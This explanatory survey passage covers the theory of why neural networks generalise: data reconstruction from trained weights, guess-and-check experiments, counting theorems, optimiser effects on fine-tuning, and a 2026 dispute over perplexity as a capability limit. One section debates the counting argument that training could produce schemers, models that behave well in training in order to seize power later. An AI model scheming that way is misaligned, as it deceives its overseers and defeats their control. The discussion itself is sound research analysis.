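The theorem allows at most about d/3 training examples when the inputs are exactly perpendicular, and fewer otherwise. Vardi and colleagues extend it to larger datasets in which only a limited number of examples lie exactly on the margin. In experiments, the same kind of change altered the predicted class of almost all examples in datasets with far more than d examples.

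### Recovering training images from the weights

The proofs from KKT conditions describe the limit of training, so they are relevant to practice only if real networks come close to satisfying those conditions. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, provide some evidence that they do. At a KKT point the weights satisfy

θ = Σ λ_i·y_i·∇f(θ, x_i)

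Someone who has the weights can treat this as a set of equations for the unknown training inputs x_i and multipliers λ_i. Haim and colleagues started from random candidate inputs and used gradient descent to reduce the difference between the two sides. They also penalised negative multipliers and pixel values outside the permitted range.

They applied this to three-layer ReLU networks that each classified 500 images, as animals or vehicles for CIFAR-10 and as odd or even digits for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network's weights, about 4.1 million in total, give more equations than the 3.1 million unknowns in 1,000 candidate images. Many reconstructions closely matched training images. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes the result as dozens of nearly pixel-perfect images. Only images on the margin can appear, because all others have a multiplier of zero.

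The networks had trained for a million epochs, to a loss below 10⁻⁶, from very small first-layer weights, so they were much closer to the theorem's assumptions than ordinary networks are. The recovered images show that the KKT equation holds well enough to be useful after finite training, but not that the networks were near the largest margin, since suboptimal KKT points satisfy the same equation.

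The equation also does not determine the training set. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many other datasets can satisfy it equally well. In a two-layer ReLU network, for example, we can replace an input x with x + ν and x − ν, each with half of x's multiplier, without changing the sum of gradients, as long as both activate the same neurons as x. If the training inputs do not span the whole input space, the replacements can be arbitrarily far from the originals.

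In experiments on CIFAR images, Refael and colleagues found that reconstruction became less accurate as they gave the attacker less information about the range of pixel values. They also found that longer training, which brings a network closer to a KKT point, made reconstruction harder. The quality of the recovered images is therefore a poor measure of how closely a network satisfies the KKT conditions.

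Researchers are still studying when the method recovers the true data. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) describes the method's theoretical foundations as incomplete, and *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) studies whether structure in the data makes recovery easier. According to *ImpMIA*, reconstruction attacks based on implicit bias had worked only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly for simple fully connected networks. *ImpMIA* uses the KKT conditions for the easier task of picking out the training examples from a given pool of candidates.

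## Whether gradient descent or the network's structure favours good solutions

Implicit-bias theory attributes good generalisation to the training method, while a rival explanation, the volume hypothesis, attributes it to the structure of the network. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so almost any search that finds a fit is likely to find one that generalises well.

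### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this idea with a method they call guess and check. It draws all the weights at random and checks whether the network classifies every training example correctly. If not, it discards the weights and draws again. This is equivalent to picking one network at random from all those that fit.

Guess and check doesn't follow a gradient, and it has no starting point that could influence the final solution. If it generalises as well as gradient descent, we don't need a bias in gradient descent towards good solutions to explain good generalisation. If it generalises worse, the difference measures how much gradient descent adds.

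Guess and check is only practical for tiny training sets. In the main experiment, described in the slides *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 using between 2 and 32 examples. A network of this size can fit all the training examples and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Yet guess and check reached similar test accuracy to stochastic gradient descent.

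That comparison grouped the networks by training loss, after rescaling the weights of each layer to a standard size. According to the slides, stochastic gradient descent would do much better without this grouping, because guess and check mostly finds networks with a higher rescaled loss. But if gradient descent tends to find solutions with a lower rescaled loss, that tendency is one of its biases, so the grouping removes part of what we want to measure.

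### A poor starting scale

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a second problem. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs large. Once the network classifies the examples correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so gradient descent almost stops while the examples are still close to the decision boundary. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number doesn't change the predicted classes.

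Peleg and Hein used 16 examples to train 2,000 LeNet networks per method to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for stochastic gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that keeps signals at a similar size from layer to layer, stochastic gradient descent reached 96.3%.

Both explanations have some support. A typical network that fits 16 examples is right on about 83% of new images, compared with about 50% for chance, and gradient descent adds more than 13 percentage points. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found. Almost all of these networks improved, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary random weights. Fitting the data in advance did no lasting harm here, unlike in the experiments that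 started from networks trained on random labels.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. Wider networks did better under gradient descent but not under guess and check, and the chance that random weights fit the data stayed the same. They conclude that gradient descent causes the benefit of width. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helped guess and check too, but they rescaled the loss in a way that isn't comparable between networks of different widths. When Peleg and Hein instead rescaled it by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input, the trend reversed. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate and either lowered the accuracy of gradient descent or didn't improve it, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the network's structure.

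### More training examples

A classifier that chose labels at random would fit 600 examples in ten classes about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries, so guess and check is impractical for larger training sets. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates indirectly what it would find. The method takes a random walk through the weight settings and penalises each combination of training and test accuracy more heavily the more often the walk has visited it. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the penalties show how many weight settings produce each one. With 300 or 600 examples, each estimate took between 11 and 27 days.

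The networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1. The table gives the test accuracy of the smallest network. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training example.

| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
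| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 for all three networks on both datasets. Pakman and colleagues use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and found that typical solutions often generalised about as well as, or better than, those from carefully tuned training.

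The trend is less clear in the error rates. On MNIST, the typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiment used Adam with a special procedure for two-valued weights, so its results may not apply to ordinary networks.

### Counting copies of a small network

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why random weights that fit the data generalise when a small network, the teacher, produces the labels. Guess and check draws each weight of a larger network, the student, from Q possible values that include zero.

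Let p be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. Such a student always fits the data, so guess and check needs about 1/p draws at most. We can think of those draws as a list made before anyone saw the training examples. A network with an error rate above ε fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). The chance that any bad network on the list fits them all is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once N is well above log(1/p)/ε. The exact theorem guarantees an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

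N > [log(1/p) + 3·log(2/δ)] / ε

We still need to show that p is not too small. Suppose the networks have one hidden layer and no biases. A student copies the teacher if some of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and the rest have an output weight of zero. The rest can have any incoming weights, so a huge number of students compute the same function.

For example, suppose there are 100 input numbers, the teacher has 5 hidden units, the student has 1,000, and each weight can take four values. Copying the teacher fixes 5·100 incoming weights and 1,000 output weights, so p is at least 4^(−1500), or about 10^(−903). Guess and check could never finish in practice, but the bound depends on p only through its logarithm. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 21,000 examples. Treating all 101,000 of the student's weights as free would raise that to 1.4 million.

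In deeper networks, the requirement is roughly the geometric mean of the requirements based on the teacher's size alone and the student's size alone. If each neuron also has its own scale factor, which can be zero and so switch the neuron off, the requirement falls to the teacher's size plus a term proportional to the student's width.

The theorem assumes that the labels are noise-free and that a small teacher network can produce them, but we usually don't know whether such a teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match ResNet18's test error on ImageNet, about 30%. It would need an eighth as many channels per layer as ResNet18, or about 241,000 weights in total. They could not check whether a network that small can produce the labels.

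### Continuous weights and wrong labels

With continuous weights, exact copies of the teacher have zero volume, because a random weight almost never equals a given number. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solved this problem for deep ReLU networks with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range.

A larger network can closely match a smaller teacher network by copying its weights and keeping the extra units off. Each copied weight can vary within a small interval around the teacher's value. The extra units stay off because they have strongly negative biases and very small incoming weights from the copied units. A unit that is off outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value in the allowed range. The resulting set of near-copies has positive volume, provided that small changes to the teacher's weights change its outputs only slightly.

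Let the teacher have width w and depth d, and the large network width W and depth D. If a random large network fits n examples to within a small tolerance, the share of new inputs on which it misses by more than that tolerance is, with high probability, at most of order

w·d·W·D / n

This leaves out logarithms and factors for the number of inputs and outputs. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, the numerator is 30,000. In a standard bound for the whole class of large networks, the numerator would be W²D², or one million.

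Madhow and Wang also allow someone to alter m of the labels after seeing the inputs. The random network has to fit the altered labels, but they measure its error against the true function. The bound becomes

W·(w·D + m)·d / n

Their proof adds a small part to the teacher that produces a narrow spike at each altered example, so the network fits all the labels and is still right almost everywhere else. In the example above, 100 wrong labels double the bound, however large the training set is. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound stops falling at about W times that share. For a network of width 100, the bound therefore guarantees nothing once 1% of the labels are wrong.

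### When guess and check fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check can be no better than chance. The proof is for matrix factorisation, where gradient descent from small weights tends to recover low-rank matrices. The training data are weighted sums of the entries of an unknown low-rank matrix, and the test uses combinations of entries that these sums do not determine.

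The first theorem covers activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z), which include linear units and tanh. As the width k grows, the probability that a random network that fits the training data also has a low test error approaches the probability for a random network drawn without using the data. For normally distributed weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k. This happens because a very wide random factorisation produces a matrix whose entries are almost independent normal numbers, so observing some linear combinations of them tells us almost nothing about combinations at right angles to those.

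An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent on two linear layers of any width recovers the matrix, given suitable measurements and small random starting weights. Alexander and colleagues call the combination the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

The second theorem shows the opposite effect for depth. If the unknown matrix has rank one, the units are linear and the random product is rescaled to length 1, guess and check fails with a probability of order 1/d, where d is the number of layers. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest. With 2 × 2 factors, each extra factor typically doubles the ratio between the two singular values, so ten extra factors raise it about a thousandfold. Nearly all deep random products are therefore close to rank one, like the unknown matrix. This would not help recover a matrix of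 higher rank.

Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one, with 15 measurements, agreed with both theorems. However, the theorem on width keeps the permitted training loss fixed as the width grows, so it does not rule out that a stricter threshold at each width would restore good generalisation.

The counting theorems are compatible with this failure, because their guarantees also weaken as the network gets wider. In the example with a five-unit teacher, widening the student from 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units raises the required number of examples from 21,000 to 1.4 million. Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed, so the theorems no longer guarantee anything once the network is wide enough.

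The similarity of the inputs may explain why Peleg and Hein saw no such collapse in wide image networks. In the matrix problem, each column is the network's output on a separate input, and these inputs are all at right angles to each other. Two pictures of a zero are much more alike. Even very wide random networks give correlated outputs on similar inputs, so fitting one picture makes the right answer on the other more likely.

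The results on depth differ for a related reason. Depth changes which functions random weights usually produce, and this helps only when one of those functions suits the task.

### A count needs a measure

All these results depend on how we draw the random weights. The training loss determines which weight settings are solutions, but not how much each one should count. When there are infinitely many solutions, "most of them" has no meaning until we choose a measure, a rule that assigns a share to every part of the set of solutions.

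The example with two weights shows this. Every solution satisfies w1 + 2·w2 = 5. The output on the new input (1, 0) is w1, so the correct output under the rule (5, 0) is 5. The table shows how often four procedures return a solution whose output is within 1 of the correct output. Guess and check accepts any weights that fit to within a tiny tolerance.

| Procedure | Share of results within 1 of the correct output |
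|---|---|
| Guess and check, both weights uniform between −10 and 10 | 10% |
| The same, but drawing the cube root of w1 uniformly | 5% |
| Gradient descent, starting weights uniform between −10 and 10 | 12% |
| Gradient descent, starting weights uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0% |

The first two procedures can return exactly the same solutions, and neither uses gradients. They differ only in how they write down w1.

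Pakman and colleagues object to using the volume that good solutions occupy in weight space as a basic explanation, calling it either tautological or ill-defined. Whether a solution generalises depends on the new data as well as the training set, so saying that good solutions have a large volume partly restates what we wanted to explain. They prefer to start from the distribution over functions that random weights produce, which tends to favour simple functions.

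Measuring the size of individual low-loss regions doesn't answer the question either, because, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out, each good region may be small if there are many of them. For a network that someone trains, we need the probability that a training run returns each solution.

### Counting possible schemers

The same kind of reasoning appears in AI safety. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training could produce schemers, meaning models that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of a counting argument. The argument is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training would serve nearly all of them. Most possible models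 that earn a high reward would therefore be schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select one.

Carlsmith finds a vaguer version of the argument more convincing: there seem to be many ways for a high-scoring model to be a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same argument would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training problems. A function picked at random from these would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. The trained network nevertheless generalised, even though networks can represent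 bad functions, as the experiments with random-label starts showed.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes, as in the table above. They also doubt that a network stores its goal in a separate component whose possible contents we could count. In their view, talk of goals describes patterns in behaviour.

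The addition example is a strong objection to counting every function or goal equally, but it is much weaker evidence about how common schemers would be under a better measure. The volume hypothesis is itself a counting argument, and it reaches an optimistic conclusion because it counts weight settings instead of functions. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem shows how different the two counts can be. To apply the theorem to scheming, we would need to know what share of the weight space, or better, of training runs, leads to schemers, but neither side provides an estimate.

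Defenders of the vaguer argument can also reply that overfitting was once a serious practical problem. Researchers kept the networks and methods that avoided it, so today's success does not show that the worry was unreasonable at the time. They could do this because a network that overfits does poorly on test data. A capable schemer would try to do well on tests, so the same trial and error might not remove scheming.

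Both sides therefore need evidence about what training favours, and they interpret the existing evidence differently. Belrose and Pope argue that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training may favour simple, misaligned solutions over a complicated set of human values, even when the training data single out aligned behaviour as the optimum. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many goals can be consistent with the same training rewards. It rates the chance that training produces undesirable long-term goals this way as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's biases and how people deploy it.

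## Language models: what a given pre-training loss leaves undetermined

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pre-training, the first stage of training, gradient descent raises the probability p that the model gives to the correct token. The loss is the average of −log p.

The image classifiers in the earlier experiments could fit all of their training examples, but a language model usually sees far more text than it can memorise. Its loss on the training text is therefore close to its loss on new text of the same kind, which leaves little of the gap that generalisation theory tries to explain. Different models can still have the same loss on the whole distribution of text, and which of them training selects remains an open question.

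This loss cannot reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If a fair coin decides the next word, the best possible model gives each outcome a probability of 50%, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. In general,

loss = entropy of the text + average divergence of the predictions from the true probabilities

The entropy is the loss of a model that predicts the true probabilities. The divergence is zero only if the predictions match those probabilities, so all models with the lowest possible loss make the same predictions on any text that can occur. In the two-weight example, by contrast, the global optima gave different outputs on new inputs. Optimal language models can still differ in the internal features they use to compute their predictions, in their outputs on sequences that cannot occur, and in how they respond to further training.

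Real language models have not reached the minimum loss, so two models with the same loss can also differ in their predictions. Suppose half of the text is prose and half is computer code. One model has a loss of 3.0 on prose and 1.0 on code, and another has 2.6 on prose and 1.4 on code. Both have an average loss of 2.0, but the first predicts code much better.

### Equal loss on synthetic text

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) made the first controlled study of this choice in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated text from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states that each produce a token), and the language model OPT. Because they could calculate the true probabilities, they knew the lowest possible loss for each source: 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 respectively. They could also generate unlimited fresh text, which ruled out memorisation.

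The models learned to fill in a hidden token in each sentence. Liu and colleagues then tested how useful the models' features were for other tasks, such as identifying which grammatical symbol had produced part of a sentence. In most of these tests they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its features, a method called linear probing.

Accuracy on the new tasks kept rising after the pre-training loss had stopped falling, and it also rose with model size. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones gained 6.9 percentage points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text. A large network can reproduce a smaller one by copying its weights, so the larger networks could have learned the same features as the smaller ones, but training led to better features.

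To compare training algorithms, Liu and colleagues trained a network of 235 million weights twice, once with ordinary AdamW and once with an added adversarial objective designed to make the features less useful without raising the pre-training loss. They also tested a hypothetical "lookup table" model, whose features are the true probabilities of the hidden tokens.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on grammar task A | Accuracy on grammar task B |
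|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| With the adversarial objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial model's loss is slightly higher than the ordinary model's, but this difference cannot explain the pattern, because the lookup table has the lowest loss and the worst features. Like the networks that started from random labels, the adversarial model proves that bad solutions exist but does not show that normal training finds them. The comparisons of training time and model size are more relevant to practice because they used normal training throughout.

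### Text supplies its own noise

Once a classifier fits every example exactly, the randomness of stochastic gradient descent vanishes, so Damian, Ma and Lee had to add noise to the labels. Training a language model doesn't require added label noise, because the next token remains uncertain even for an optimal model.

We can calculate the size of the noise for the coin. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability p, and the model predicts p correctly. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for heads is p − 1 when the coin lands heads and p when it lands tails. This slope averages zero, and its variance is p(1 − p), which is also the curvature of the loss. Liu and colleagues show that this equality between variance and curvature also holds for all the weights of a language model at a global optimum.

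The noise is therefore strongest in the directions of greatest curvature. They prove that stochastic gradient descent with very small steps then drifts along the set of global optima in a direction that reduces the sum of the curvatures. The number of steps this takes grows as 1/η², so halving the step size η quadruples it. The theorem assumes that training has already reached an optimum and that the optima form a smooth surface. It also covers only plain stochastic gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW.

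Flatter models had better features in these experiments. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model was flatter than the adversarial model, with a summed curvature of 8.0 against 19.3, and more accurate, at 55.7% against 50.2%. This correlation does not settle the wider dispute about flatness, but Liu and colleagues also prove that flatness helps in a small example.

In that example, every sentence contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the model has to recover one hidden bracket. Two neurons can do this by counting the visible brackets of each type. A large set of random neurons can also do it with suitable output weights, but they rely on large positive and negative contributions that cancel, which makes the loss sharper. The new task is to calculate the difference between the two counts in arbitrary sequences, where the difference can be much larger than one. Liu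 and colleagues prove that the features of the flattest solution allow a perfect score on this task with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n) after n examples, or 99.9% for ten. However, the flattest solution happens to suit the new task because both tasks use the same count.

### Optimisers and forgetting

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. They think an optimiser also restricts which functions training can reach, so people could choose one for the kind of solution it produces, even if it is slower.

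One proposal from Pascanu and colleagues multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's absolute value. With a power of 1, a weight of 0.01 changes 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1 if their original gradients are equal. Training then leaves many weights near zero, for the same reason that diagonal networks favour sparse solutions. They acknowledge that rewriting the network could have the same effect, but people who adapt an existing model often can't change its structure.

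They also ran small experiments on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. Training with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how weights in the same matrix interact, gave a higher average accuracy over the three tasks than AdamW or plain stochastic gradient descent. The features learned with Shampoo also had a lower effective rank. In another test, they trained a network on the digits two classes at a time. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it retained some accuracy on earlier pairs.

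Pascanu and colleagues compare these examples to thought experiments. Their results show that the choice of optimiser can affect forgetting. But they tuned each optimiser separately and did not match the training losses, so the results don't show how much the choice matters at equal loss or in large models.

### Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning

Developers usually adapt a pre-trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. If models with similar pre-training losses respond differently to fine-tuning, choosing an optimiser by the pre-training loss it reaches can be a mistake.

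This question matters in practice because several developers now use Muon to pre-train large models. *Muon Meets Mamba* (Battalov, Kramin and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Muon matched AdamW's quality on transformers with about 52% of the computation. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested whether Muon's advantage lasts after fine-tuning. They trained models of 30 million to 600 million parameters (weights) on 150 million to 154 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on two mathematics datasets, a set of general instructions and a collection of music data, for a total of nearly 600 pre-training runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

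A model can learn a new task well but forget much of what it knew. Li and colleagues therefore measured two losses after fine-tuning, one on new text from the fine-tuning task and one on web text. They varied the learning rate to find the best combinations of the two losses that each pre-trained model could reach.

Muon reached a lower pre-training loss than AdamW at every data budget. With little pre-training data, Muon models also had a better trade-off between learning the fine-tuning task and forgetting, but with more data AdamW models did better. On StackMathQA, a collection of mathematical questions and answers, a Muon model with 60 million parameters was still ahead after 2.4 billion tokens of pre-training. At larger budgets, up to 38.4 billion tokens, the AdamW model learned the task better and forgot less.

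On this dataset, the crossover fell from 320 tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters to 10 for models with 600 million. The total number of tokens at the crossover changed much less, from 9.6 billion to 6 billion. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and a common rule for using computation efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters trained by that rule would already be past the crossover. The crossover varied between datasets, but it generally fell as model size increased.

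Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Muon models with both Muon and AdamW, so an unsuitable fine-tuning method does not explain the reversal. It also persisted when they chose the pre-training settings by the results after fine-tuning instead of by the pre-training loss. This second check matters because, according to Li and colleagues, Watts and colleagues (2026) found in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* that the settings with the lowest pre-training loss do not always give the best model after fine-tuning, and that pre-training which seeks flatter solutions reduces forgetting. They also cite Springer and colleagues, who showed that longer pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune because its performance becomes more sensitive to changes in the weights.

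### What the loss misses in a prediction

To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues look at the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens. Their margin-to-spread ratio is the correct token's score minus the average score of the wrong tokens, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. A higher ratio means that most wrong tokens stay below the correct one when something disturbs the scores.

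The loss does not determine this ratio. Suppose there are three possible tokens and two models each give the correct one a probability of 98.7%, so their losses are equal. The ratio is about 25 if a model gives the wrong tokens 0.8% and 0.53%, but about 4 if it gives them 1.26% and 0.07%.

Li and colleagues prove a result about this ratio for a simple memory, a d × d matrix that stores N facts. Each fact pairs a random key with a random value, and the data budget is γ = N/d. They compare one step of gradient descent from zero with one step of idealised Muon. When γ and d are large, gradient descent's ratio divided by Muon's is approximately

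(3π/8) · (1 − 0.9/γ)

which rises towards 1.18 as the budget grows.

Under gradient descent, the squared spread of the wrong scores is about d³(γ + 2). The γ term comes from interference by all the other stored facts, and the 2 comes from the two facts being compared, the one the memory is looking up and the wrong one it might return. The 2 accounts for half of the total at γ = 2 but only 9% at γ = 20. Muon's spread barely depends on the budget when γ is large, so gradient descent improves relative to Muon as the 2 becomes less important. The leading terms give a crossover near six facts per dimension, although the approximation is rough at such small budgets.

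The same trend appeared in simulations with 10,000 steps and in the trained language models, where AdamW takes the place of gradient descent. Muon had the higher ratio at small data budgets and AdamW at large ones. This supports the explanation, but a gap remains in the theory because AdamW behaves more like sign descent than gradient descent in the margin theorems for classifiers. The crossover in the ratio also does not always occur at the same budget as the crossover in fine-tuning.

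Muon and Shampoo both treat each weight matrix as a whole, but Shampoo reduced forgetting in Pascanu and colleagues' experiments, while Muon increased it at large budgets. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. However, the reversal within Li and colleagues' experiments shows that an optimiser's effect on forgetting can depend on the amount of data.

### Evidence that the loss is enough

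Other experiments suggest that pre-training loss captures almost everything. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared two ways to continue training when fresh text runs out: repeating the text and having another model paraphrase it. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, about the same range as Li and colleagues used.

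Qin and colleagues plotted the models' performance on standard benchmarks against their loss on held-out text. The results for all model sizes and both data strategies fell on a single curve. From this, they conclude that validation loss is "a sufficient statistic for downstream capability regardless of training settings".

That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. The researchers trained every model with AdamW and mostly chose the settings that gave the lowest validation loss, so they did not test whether different optimisers produce models on the same curve. They also tested the pre-trained models without fine-tuning. A model's features could adapt poorly to a new task even if its current predictions are as good as expected from its loss.

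The choice of tests also explains part of the agreement. Small models score close to chance on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so on these benchmarks Qin and colleagues measured how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer. This measure is also a prediction loss, so it would be expected to follow the pre-training loss closely. The second plot is stronger evidence because it shows average accuracy on five tests of reading and language understanding.

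Comparing a wide range of models can also hide differences between models with equal loss. If average accuracy rises by 30 percentage points from the worst model to the best, a two-point difference between models with equal loss would look like ordinary scatter around the curve. Liu and colleagues used a more sensitive test, comparing models with almost identical losses, and found differences of 2.0 to 6.9 points between model sizes. Their models were also close to the lowest possible loss, where the loss varies too little to explain much.

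Both sets of findings could be true. The loss may predict what a model can do before fine-tuning, at least for models trained in similar ways, without reflecting differences in how well models adapt. Researchers could check this by running Qin and colleagues' benchmarks on the Muon and AdamW models before and after fine-tuning. If both groups fall on the same curve of benchmark score against loss before fine-tuning but not afterwards, the difference lies in adaptation. If they fall on different curves even before fine-tuning, the single curve holds only for models trained with the same optimiser.

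### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026 this question became part of a dispute about AI policy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the pre-training loss, so both rank models in the same order. Pachocki regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data.

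Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross certain limits until they understood their models better and could monitor them more reliably. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the limits would use perplexity "and other measurements". OpenAI also published the logarithm of perplexity, which is a loss, for its own models. It falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models.

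*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates, from 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own code, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure a week later, calling perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit or say who would check that developers complied.

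Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, and published Anthropic's own curve. But the loss does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these examples, with a capability index on which higher numbers are better:

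| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but their index scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses score 130, 133 and 140.

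Unlike the synthetic-text experiments, these comparisons don't show that pre-training produced different features at the same loss. The o1 and o3 models had much more reinforcement learning aimed at step-by-step reasoning, which could have raised their index scores even if all the models compared had started from identical pre-trained models. The cause matters little to whether loss limits capability, because the same loss is compatible with very different abilities either way. OpenAI accepts part of this point. Its essay states that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

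An average over all text can also hide improvements in rare abilities. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard mathematical problem. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 90% would lower the average loss by only 0.0002, about a hundredth of the yearly fall in OpenAI's figures before 2026. Still, many abilities have improved together as the loss fell, which is the main argument for using the loss as a measure of ability. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics.

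Kaplan also objects that, once the loss became a limit, developers could change its measured value by how they organise training or format the test text. They might also rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover and which could be more dangerous. Each company measures the loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the loss falls at different companies but not its actual values.

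The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Pachocki also wants other measurements and Kaplan wants to keep using the loss. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.
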